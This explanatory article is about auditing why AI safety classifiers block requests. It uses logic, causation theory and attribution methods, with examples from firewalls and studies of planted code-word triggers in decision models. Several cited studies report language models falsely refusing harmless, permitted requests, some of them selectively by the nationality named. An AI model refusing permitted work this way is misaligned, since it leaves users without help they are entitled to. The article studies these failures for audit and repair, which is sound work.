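# Auditing safety classifier decisions that have several possible causes

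## Why one refusal can have several causes

A safety classifier is a model or rule that checks a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and decides whether to block it, flag it or reroute it to another model. Developers use these classifiers to keep language models from helping with harmful things such as malware and weapons. A refusal is any response that declines a request, whether it comes from the answering model or a separate classifier.

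When a safety classifier blocks a request, the user usually sees only an error code or a stock sentence. But the request had many features, and more than one of them may have been enough to block it. These can include good reasons to block, such as a plan to attack somebody, and bad ones, such as a nationality or a harmless word that often appears in attacks. An auditor wants to know which features caused the refusal. The obvious method is to change one feature and see whether the decision changes, but this can fail even on a filter with only three rules.

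### The layers that can stop a request

A request to a commercial model goes through several checks. The first is an input classifier, which assesses the request before the answering model receives it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a recent classifier that is itself a language model. It generates a label that combines a verdict (safe or unsafe) with a policy category, and a prompt that carries several kinds of risk can get several labels. For benchmark reports, its developers reduce the labels to "safe" or "unsafe", which discards the record of several causes.

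The answering model comes next, and its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's refusal training covers disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. The model generates this kind of refusal as text, without triggering a rule, so an auditor has no rule number to look up.

Other checks apply to the answer. In Astra's higher-risk uses, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text, a separate check examines it, and the answer either resumes or stops for good. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that refusals from the classifiers on Claude models can also arrive mid-answer.

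A request can also fail because of account rules rather than anything in the request itself. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business customer has not given its end users separate identifiers, the suspension may cover the whole organisation. A harmless request can then fail because of something a colleague sent.

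### How several signals become one output

Amazon's cloud service lets customers assemble a guardrail from denied topics, word filters, content filters and other policies. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the input against all the policies in parallel, and if the guardrail intervenes, the user gets one preset message. A text that matched both a denied topic and a listed word can thus produce the same message as a text that matched the word alone. Such an output is a general verdict, a court term for a result given without its grounds. An itemised verdict gives a separate finding for each ground. OpenAI's moderation model comes closer to an itemised verdict because it returns one overall flag plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

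OpenAI sets that overall flag to true if any category is flagged, which is the simplest rule for combining signals. Another rule uses the highest score. The *OpenAI Moderation* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a wrapper around the same model. The wrapper rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. The two rules are similar because, with one threshold for all categories, the highest score exceeds it exactly when at least one score does.

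A weighted sum behaves differently:

$$\text{block if } \; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge T$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if rule $i$ matches and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the rule's weight, and $T$ is the threshold. A clear public example from outside AI is CRS, a rule set for web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites. In CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a match with a "critical" rule adds 5 points, an "error" 4, a "warning" 3 and a "notice" 2. By default, the firewall blocks a request whose score reaches 5.

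Suppose a request matches two critical rules, for 10 points. Either match alone would have been enough, so the decision is overdetermined, and the firewall still blocks the request if one match is removed. Now suppose the threshold is raised to 7 and a request matches one critical rule and one notice. The two matches reach 7 only together, so they are joint triggers, and removing either one lets the request through. A test that changes one thing at a time therefore finds joint triggers easily but misses the triggers of an overdetermined decision. In a mixed case, with matches worth 5, 5 and 2 against a threshold of 7, no single match is sufficient or necessary to block the request.

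Ordinary safety systems can have more than enough reasons to block a request. More than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a website's database. A real attack easily collects 15 or 20 points, several times the firewall's default threshold for blocking. Majority votes can also exceed the number needed for a decision. The system in *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses classifiers on several layers of a model and releases an answer only if more than half of them vote "safe". If four out of five classifiers voted against an answer, changing any one vote would not change the decision.

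Joint triggers can also be in different layers. For accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra declines most of the dual-use cybersecurity help (help that serves attackers and defenders alike) it ordinarily gives. Such a refusal depends on both the request and the account's status. An auditor who repeats the request from a fresh account will probably get an answer, and may wrongly conclude that the user's complaint was mistaken.

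### Triggers and grounds

An audit has to distinguish triggers from grounds, because the word "signal" can mean either. A trigger is a feature of the input that can push the system towards blocking, such as the word "exploit". A ground is the reason for blocking that the trigger stands for, such as a policy clause against writing exploits. A surface cue is a trigger without a good ground, such as a word or style that often accompanies harmful requests but does not make a request harmful.

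Surface cues cause false refusals, in which a model refuses a request that the policy permits. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 safe prompts of types that tend to trigger refusals, and marked the words in each that might cause one. The prompts include harmless questions about historical events, such as one about the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of the questions in this category, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none.

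*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such cues to the training data. A typical training example pairs a harmful query with a refusal. One query asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training ties the refusal to both the harmful part of the query (breaking in, stealing) and the harmless remainder (a filing cabinet, documents, an office). To test this, the researchers had another model remove the harm from such queries. The example became a question about getting documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". Before the safety training, a Llama 3 model refused about 4% of these cleaned-up queries. After training on harmful queries alone, it refused all of them.

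The 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. A second run, which added harmless examples to the training data, gives better evidence. In that run the model refused 71% of the cleaned-up queries. When the researchers reworded the queries to remove details such as the filing cabinet, the rate fell to 45%, so resemblance to the training queries caused some of the refusals. When such a model refuses the original burglary question, the refusal is therefore often overdetermined, because the harmful intent may well be enough to cause it and, in most cases, the harmless remainder is enough too.

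Translation can also help distinguish a refusal triggered by wording from one based on a concern about content. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused neutral sentence templates 169 times in English and never in Swahili, and that 61.5% of the refusals fell under race or ethnicity. A concern about the content would presumably have led to at least some refusals in Swahili, so the difference suggests that the model was reacting to the English wording.

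### A filter with three triggers

Take a filter that blocks a message if at least one of these holds:

- H: the message seeks help attacking someone else's computer.
- K: the message contains a word from a list, such as "exploit".
- N: the message names a certain nationality.

In symbols, the filter blocks a message if H ∨ K ∨ N, where ∨ means "or". In message A, the writer asks how to get into a former employer's mail server and mentions being of that nationality, so H and N are true. Message B is harmless. In it, an administrator asks which update closes a known exploit on the office file server and mentions that the office staff are of that nationality, so K and N are true.

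A simple fairness test changes the nationality, leaves everything else alone, and compares the results.

| Message | H | K | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | blocked |
| A, other nationality | yes | no | no | blocked |
| B | no | yes | yes | blocked |
| B, other nationality | no | yes | no | blocked |
| B, no listed word | no | no | yes | blocked |
| B, no listed word, other nationality | no | no | no | allowed |

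Nationality makes no difference in the first four rows, so the filter passes even though it has a rule that blocks people for naming a nationality. The tester has applied the but-for test, checking whether the decision would have been different without one trigger. In law and philosophy, this test is known to be weak when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. Testing the listed word on its own has the same problem, since message B stays blocked without it. Only the last two rows, where neither H nor K is present, reveal the nationality rule.

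Trained models can acquire something like N even if nobody writes it into a policy. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusals of harmful prompts that differ in the group they name. Prompts about Americans, Canadians and the French had consistently low refusal rates, while the rate for Mexicans was among the top three in every model. Like message A, all these prompts gave a proper ground for refusal, so the difference was visible only because the models did not refuse every harmful prompt. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a Llama 3.2 model told to answer as a North Korean refused even prompts about a crowded bus or a father's return home.

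On the other side, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) finds that each model's refusals of politically sensitive prompts were similar across countries. Llama 8B refused often for every country, so the sensitive content may have hidden an effect of the country. That explanation does not work for Mixtral 8x7B, which complied at a high rate for every country. Auditors would need to check case by case whether a given model has an N.

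### Why the basis matters when the result is right

Message A deserved its block and would have been blocked with or without the nationality rule, so whether that rule also fired arguably doesn't matter for this message alone. It does matter for the other messages the filter handles, and for people who appeal the filter's decisions or try to fix it.

The administrator who wrote message B might appeal. OpenAI lets users contact support if they think it has wrongly limited their access, but the error they see gives only the code "cyber_policy", so they have to guess the reason. The administrator would naturally explain that "exploit" was innocent here. A reviewer could accept this explanation and clear the message of K without clearing it of N.

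The same problem affects repairs. If engineers delete "exploit" from the list, message B stays blocked, and they may decide that the fix failed or that the message was bad after all. Firewall operators also face this problem. CRS has an optional setting called early blocking, which lets the firewall block a request based on its headers (the technical preamble) without inspecting the body. The log then shows only the matches in the headers. An operator who corrects a false alarm there may find that the same request, sent again, triggers more false alarms in the body, from existing rules that the firewall had not run before.

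A hidden ground does its harm on later inputs. A message that names the nationality and has neither H nor K will trigger the rule that the fairness test missed. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows the same effect in a trained model. The researchers took 256 harmful queries and chose five keywords. For each keyword, they trained a version of the model on data in which only the roughly 51 responses to queries with that word explicitly stated a refusal. The other responses gave a rationale without such a statement. All the training queries were harmful, so declining was always correct. The researchers then tested each version on 250 queries that looked harmful but were not, 50 for each keyword. Each version complied less often with the harmless queries that contained its own keyword, and about as often as before with the rest. Correct refusals on harmful queries would not have revealed which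 word each version had learned.

### Proper, improper and disputed grounds

A ground for refusal is improper if the stated policy does not allow it or the auditor's own standard forbids it, so calling a ground improper means little until the auditor names the standard. The published policy is the easiest standard to apply. Under Anthropic's policy, the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should stop ransomware and malware development. General IT administration and patch management count as benign, and message B belongs in that category.

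Even so, the policy does not entirely rule out K. Anthropic also says it keeps a "safety margin", which means it deliberately blocks some benign requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Blocking message B because of the word "exploit" would be a false refusal of a kind Anthropic has said it accepts, but the margin would not justify a block based on nationality.

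Law is another standard, and it can forbid a ground for refusal that a policy permits. An auditor may also apply their own norm, for example that a system should never treat two people differently because of where they come from. These standards can disagree. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict access to its advanced cybersecurity programme in "high-risk jurisdictions", which makes a user's location a stated ground. That ground doesn't cover the nationality of a person the user mentions, though a crude rule could easily treat the two alike.

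People can agree on why a classifier refused a request and still disagree about whether the reason was proper. Anthropic's "frontier_llm" refusal category, for example, covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that benign machine learning work can also trigger it. The reason is proper under the contract, but an auditor who thinks safety classifiers should block requests only to prevent harm to others would call it improper. Experiments on the classifier cannot settle this disagreement.

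## What theory says when each trigger alone would be enough

After naming a standard, an auditor still has to find out which triggers produced a given block. The filter H ∨ K ∨ N would still block message A (H and N) or message B (K and N) if either one of the message's triggers were removed, so under the but-for test, no single trigger caused either block. This result is incomplete, because a message with none of the three triggers gets through.

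Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the same puzzle with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would start the fire. On a naive reading of the but-for test, neither caused it. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give the pattern in logical form. When x, y and z are all true, the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ z stays true if only x or only y becomes false, but turns false if both do.

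### Sufficient, necessary and complete reasons

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) treats a classifier as a formula over yes/no features, like H ∨ K ∨ N. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the input's own features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. Message B has two sufficient reasons, {K} and {N}. The set {K, N} also guarantees the block, but it is not a sufficient reason because either feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

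The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". It is K ∨ N for message B and H ∨ N for message A. A characteristic of the input is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, so neither message has a necessary characteristic.

This explains why the but-for test failed. If some sufficient reason doesn't contain a characteristic, changing that characteristic leaves the reason intact, so the decision stands. But Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing one necessary characteristic always changes the decision. So a test that changes one characteristic at a time finds the necessary characteristics and nothing else.

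The test works much better on messages that the filter allows. A message gets through only if H, K and N are all absent, so adding any one of them leads to a block. With this filter, an auditor would do better to add the nationality to allowed messages than to remove it from blocked ones.

Darwiche and Hirth accept "the decision was made because of X" only if X is the only sufficient reason. By that rule, the filter blocked message B neither because of the word "exploit" nor because of the nationality. They also define a longer form, "even if … because", as in "the filter would block message B even if it did not contain 'exploit', because it names the nationality". That sentence is true, since {N} is the only sufficient reason left once K is removed. An administrator who read a refusal notice written this way would know that explaining the word "exploit" won't be enough.

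A list of the rules that matched can omit sufficient reasons for a decision. Suppose a filter blocks messages from free accounts if they contain word A, and messages from paid accounts if they contain word B. A free account sends a message containing both words. Only the first rule matches, which gives one sufficient reason, word A plus the free account. But the two words together are also a sufficient reason, since the filter would block the message from either kind of account, and no rule contains that pair. Darwiche and Hirth warn that an algorithm can miss reasons of this kind if it lists only enough sufficient reasons to reproduce the classifier. Their method computes the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the classifier's circuit, even if the number of sufficient reasons is exponential. The classifier must first be compiled into a suitable logical circuit, which researchers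 have done for Bayesian networks and some types of neural network.

The sender of a blocked message often wants to know what to change. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the answer a necessary reason, a term the 2020 paper used differently. For yes/no features, it is a smallest set of features that changes the decision when every feature in it is changed. Message B has one necessary reason, {K, N}.

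Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision, are closely related to this idea. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that such explanations use but-for reasoning and miss overdetermination. Whether they miss it for message B depends on how many features the explanation may change, since an explanation that may change two features will return {K, N}. The criticism is stronger for a filter that applies K and N only to accounts with a risk flag R, and so blocks if (K ∨ N) ∧ R. The smallest change is then to use an account without the flag, and an explanation that stops there never mentions the nationality.

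### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature protected if the classifier should not use it. Their logic takes the list of protected features as given, so the auditor's standard determines which features are on it. A decision is biased if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, could change it. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is biased.

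A decision is biased, meaning that changing only protected features could reverse it, exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If one sufficient reason contains none, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same. If every sufficient reason contains one, the unprotected features alone can't guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected features would reverse it.

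They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that a classifier is biased from a decision that is itself unbiased.

The paper's example is a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected features. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. She would have been admitted from any town, so the decision is unbiased, but one of her sufficient reasons is "good grades and a rich town", so the classifier is biased. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. His sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and a rich town". Each contains a protected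 feature, so the decision is biased, even though no single protected feature appears in both. A tester who changed only Bob's sex or only his town would still see him admitted.

Message B behaves like Lisa's application if only N is protected, and like Bob's if K and N both are:

| Message | Sufficient reasons | Decision if N is protected | Decision if K and N are protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {H}, {N} | unbiased | unbiased |
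| B | {K}, {N} | unbiased | biased |
| B, no listed word | {N} | biased | biased |

If N is protected, the block on message B is unbiased because the reason {K} contains no protected feature, but the reason {N} still shows that the classifier is biased. The proof of the theorem gives a way to find a biased decision by keeping the features in that reason and removing everything else that could cause a block. This leaves message B without the listed word, which is the case that revealed the nationality rule earlier.

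If K is also protected, both reasons contain a protected feature and the decision itself becomes biased. Whether K should be protected depends on the standard. Anthropic's "safety margin" arguably permits blocks on words like "exploit", while a standard that forbids reliance on surface cues would protect K. Auditors applying these two standards would reach different verdicts on message B even if they agreed on every fact about the filter.

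The label "unbiased" is easy to misread. When only N is protected, the decision to block message B counts as unbiased even though the nationality was enough to block it. The definition of a biased decision is a but-for test on all the protected features at once, so it misses N when an unprotected trigger such as K would have blocked the message anyway. An auditor who had the complete reason, K ∨ N, could prove from message B alone that the filter is biased, but seeing only the word "blocked" isn't enough to prove this.

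### What theories of causation say

The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is legal theory's best-known fix for the but-for test. The legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) states it formally. An event A caused an outcome if A belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without A.

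For message B, the set {K} is sufficient and the empty set is not, so K is a cause. By the same reasoning, the set {N} shows that N is a cause. The set {K, N} doesn't show that either trigger is a cause, because it remains sufficient when either one is removed, but the test requires only that some suitable set exists. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) calls this weak necessity, because the cause has to be necessary for one set to be sufficient, regardless of other sufficient sets.

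The test is also useful for joint triggers. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) explains that John Stuart Mill took the whole sufficient set to be the cause, whereas J. L. Mackie, whose view is closer to the NESS test, counted each element as a cause. If a filter blocked only messages that combined a listed word with the nationality, the nationality would be a cause in its own right under the NESS test, which is what an auditor looking for improper grounds needs to know.

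*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". It proposes fixing a causal model and calling a set of events sufficient if bringing them about guarantees the outcome in that model. For a filter that decides in one step, any sufficient set in which K is necessary contains a minimal sufficient set that includes K, which is a sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. The NESS causes of a block are therefore exactly the features that appear in its complete reason.

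The Halpern–Pearl definition starts from the causal model, which describes the system with equations. Here the equation is Blocked = max(H, K, N), where each trigger is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Roughly, K caused the block if K and the block both happened and the block depends on K under some permitted contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables. For message B, the contingency is N = 0, under which the filter blocks the message if K is present and allows it if not. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) applies the definition to two arsonists who each drop a match. Each match is a cause of the fire, whether one would have been enough or the fire needed both.

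The later version in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets the auditor hold other variables only at their actual values. That rules out setting N = 0 for message B, so neither K nor N alone is a cause any longer. The cause is "K and N" together, and each trigger is part of it. Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

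*What caused what?* (2017) objects that the 2015 definition arguably has the logic backwards, because it names the pair as the cause when either trigger is enough and names each trigger separately when the outcome needs both. Much of this dispute disappears for a one-step filter, where the 2015 definition picks out Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons and the NESS test picks out the members of sufficient reasons. If the administrator asks what would have had to be different, the right answer is {K, N}, and if the auditor asks what was enough, it is {K} and {N}.

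The order of events matters in real systems because they have layers. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Similarly, an input classifier might stop message A for H before it reaches an answering model that would have refused it for N. A formula that covers only the system's inputs and outputs still gives the sufficient reasons {H} and {N}, as before. But N played no part in this block, because the answering model never received the message.

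The Halpern–Pearl definition can express this only if the model has separate variables for what each layer did. Without them, both throws count as causes of the broken bottle, and both H and N count as causes of the block. Firewall operators face this situation with CRS's early blocking, because the rules for the body never run. A model with these variables better explains why this request failed, but the auditor still needs to know about N to predict the outcome of the next request.

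An auditor can also miss a cause by leaving its variable out of the causal model. Halpern notes that smoking can never be identified as a cause of lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. GPT-6 Astra declines more dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so an auditor whose causal model covers only the text of the request could never identify the account's status as a cause.

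### How responsible is each trigger?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the Halpern–Pearl definition into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters have to switch before any single remaining vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. With a 6–5 result, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

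In message B, removing one trigger makes the other decisive, so K and N each get 1/2. If the filter had required both, each would get 1. In a message with H, K and N, the nationality (N) drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If a request produces four critical matches in the CRS firewall, each enough on its own to reach the default threshold of 5 points, each match gets 1/4.

Responsibility is a misleading measure of how bad an improper ground is. The nationality rule is the same in all these messages, but its responsibility falls as other triggers are added. Responsibility is a better guide to how hard the rule is to find, because an auditor has to change k + 1 features at once to see the rule's effect. An audit that changes at most two features at a time can find only triggers with a responsibility of at least 1/2. With 20 candidate features, there are 190 pairs to try and 1,140 triples.

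Halpern (2014) concedes that the definition is naive; for example, it ignores weights. In the earlier example, where the matches are worth 5, 5 and 2 points and the threshold is 7, each match gets 1/2, even the one worth 2 points. Halpern considers weighting the variables, or counting how many different changes would make a cause decisive, but doesn't settle on either.

An auditor may also be unsure of the filter's rule. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believes about the situation. Suppose an auditor of message B thinks three possibilities are equally likely: the filter ignores nationality, nationality is enough by itself, or nationality counts only together with the listed word. Nationality's degree of responsibility would be 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively, so its degree of blame is the average, 1/2. An auditor who knew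 that either trigger was enough would also get 1/2. If a report gives only this number, readers can't tell whether the auditor was unsure of the rule or knew that either trigger was enough.

Listing every cause is hard. Woydt and colleagues give the first algorithm that provably finds all the causes of an outcome under the 2015 definition, and no false ones. It was practical for up to 15 variables in tests on random yes/no models, and it needs the system's equations as input. The algorithm could be enough for a small rule-based filter, but the auditor of a trained language model has no such equations.

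### Attribution scores for two triggers

Attribution scores also give each feature a number, but most are computed by dividing the output among the features, without any definition of cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes one large family of scores based mainly on a value function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. For message B, let the output be 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "allowed". Under the "or" rule, v is 0 with neither trigger and 1 with K, N or both. Under an "and" rule, v is 1 only with both.

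Leave-one-out is the change in output when one feature is removed. For K, it is v({K, N}) − v({N}), which is 1 − 1 = 0 under "or" and 1 − 0 = 1 under "and".

The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added. The two triggers, K and N, can be added in two orders. Under "or", K adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 1/2. Under "and", K adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it also gets 1/2.

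The interaction score measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

$$v(\{K,N\}) - v(\{K\}) - v(\{N\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under "or" and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under "and". A negative score means that the triggers duplicate each other, and a positive score means that both are needed.

| What blocks the message | Leave-one-out (K, N) | Shapley value (K, N) | Interaction |
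|---|---|---|---|
| K or N | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| K and N together | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| K only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| something else in the message | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Shapley values alone don't distinguish "or" from "and", however many triggers there are, because each of n triggers gets 1/n under either rule. An auditor who sees ½ for the nationality knows that it matters but not whether it would block a harmless message by itself, which is usually what the auditor wants to find out.

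Leave-one-out fails differently because it gives both triggers a score of zero whether each was sufficient alone or the filter blocked the message for some third reason. Removing both triggers together distinguishes these cases, because the message then gets through only in the first.

Two other popular methods run into the same difficulty as Shapley values. Integrated gradients is for models with a smooth output. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

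$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

A smooth version of "or" is K + N − KN, and a smooth version of "and" is KN. On the straight line from a baseline with neither trigger (K = N = 0) to an input with both (K = N = 1), K and N both equal α at point α. The slope with respect to K is therefore 1 − α under "or" and α under "and". Integrating either slope from α = 0 to α = 1 gives 1/2.

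LIME makes random changes to the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of K and N, the fitted coefficients are again 1/2 and 1/2 under both rules, and only the constant term differs. The coefficients are the same because the linear model has no term for the interaction between K and N.

All of these calculations also depend on what "absent" means. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Suppose the auditor's baseline is an ordinary message from the administrator's office that names the same nationality. The filter blocks the baseline too, so there is no difference in output to divide between K and N, and both get a Shapley value of 0.

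Another common choice is to define v(S) as the average output over real messages that share the features in S. This can give credit to a feature that the filter ignores. Suppose a filter blocks only on H, which occurs in 10% of all messages but in 80% of messages that contain "exploit" (K). For a message with both H and K, v is 0.1 with no features known, 0.8 with K, and 1 with H or with both. The Shapley value of K is the average of 0.7 and 0, or 0.35. An auditor could easily mistake this for evidence that the filter reacts to "exploit".

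### The impossibility theorem and direct queries

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general negative result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP, the usual implementation of Shapley values for machine learning, and integrated gradients have both properties.

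Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes when one feature changes a little, and decides by looking only at the attribution. The specificity of this test is its lowest chance of correctly reporting "no change", over all the models whose output doesn't change. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of correctly reporting "change", over all the models whose output changes in a given way. The theorem states that

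$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves ½ for both. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score, so the score alone can't rule out any behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute this partly to the baseline, because completeness ties the score to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

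The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously near the input, with some of the baseline's weight outside the range the auditor cares about. In addition, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

So the theorem doesn't directly cover yes/no triggers. With only K and N, Shapley values of 0 and ½ mean different things, as the table shows. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues have a smaller result on how often they are wrong, for very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random. Under certain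 conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, but less than half.

Their alternative is to state the question exactly and then query the model until the answer is clear. They prove that this works if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. To check whether a feature can move the output by at least ε within a distance δ, a test with n random queries never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

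$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Yes/no triggers take less work to test when there are few of them. The four versions of message B, with and without K and with and without N, form a crossed design that determines every number in its row of the table. Three triggers need 8 versions, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. An auditor with a specific suspicion can often use far fewer. For example, the two versions of message B without the listed word are enough to learn whether the nationality alone leads to a block. This test needs no attribution score, and its result doesn't depend on a baseline.

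### Text has no fixed list of features

All of this assumes that someone has already divided the message into yes/no features. For a filter with three written rules, the rules supply the features. For a trained classifier, the auditor has to choose them, and the choice affects the results. Suppose message B also contained "payload", another word on the list. An auditor who treats "contains a listed word" as one feature gives the nationality a Shapley value of ½ and a responsibility of ½. An auditor who treats each word as its own feature gets ⅓ for both scores. {N} is a sufficient reason either way, which is one argument for reporting sufficient reasons instead of scores.

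But sufficient reasons are hard to apply to text, because they must guarantee the decision whatever the rest of the input is. A trained classifier that blocks most messages containing "exploit" will probably let some through. The word is then not a sufficient reason for the block, and the smallest set of features that does guarantee it may be nearly the whole message. In practice an auditor has to settle for something weaker, such as a set of features that led to a block in most of the messages tried.

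The auditor also can't always switch a feature off. Deleting the nationality from message B produces a different text from replacing it with another nationality, and the classifier may treat the two texts differently. H is even harder to switch off, because the intent to attack isn't in any particular word. To remove it from message A, the auditor has to write a new question about the mail server, which will differ from the old one in much more than H.

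## Tests of whether attribution methods find every trigger

The calculations so far started from a known rule. Nobody knows the full rule of a trained classifier, so there is usually nothing to check an attribution score against. Researchers can instead plant a rule by making a model react to particular words, then check whether an attribution method finds some or all of those words.

### Planted code words

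*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports this test on "System 1" decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Companies use them for routing, triage and policy checks, so they are similar to safety classifiers.

Each test case had a routine medical note that the models would normally give a less than 2% probability of being an emergency. Delaunay put the planted rule in the question, telling the model to classify the patient as needing immediate care, whatever the symptoms, if the note contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules were triggered by one code word, some by any one of two or three, and some only by two together. Another group of cases added a decoy to the note, such as "velvety" next to "velvet". Each model got all 86 cases both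 as a three-way choice and as a yes/no question, in separate requests because bundling questions changed some answers. The attribution methods then removed words from the note and left the question unchanged.

An attribution method can only find a rule that the model follows. The smallest of the five models, Tev1-0.8B, followed the planted rule 33.7% of the time, and the other four followed it between 88.4% and 96.5% of the time. Delaunay ran the attribution methods on all but the largest model and counted only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

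The main measure is precision. For a rule with three triggers, this is the share of the three highest-scoring words that are triggers.

| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley (probability) | Shapley (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two words, "or" | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three words, "or" | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two words, "and" | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
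| One word and a decoy | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Leave-one-out finds joint triggers but misses some of the triggers in an overdetermined decision. With three "or" triggers, it found about two on average. In theory it should give all three a score of zero, but a real model's probability changes slightly when a trigger is removed, which can be enough to rank that word near the top.

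The Shapley values probably succeed because of the versions of the note that they weight most heavily. Both variants use KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many subsets of the words. It gives the most weight to subsets with nearly all the words or hardly any. When a code word is the only word left in the note, no other trigger can mask its effect. This resembles the advice to add a suspected trigger to an allowed message instead of removing it from a blocked one. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original note, and most of those still contain another trigger.

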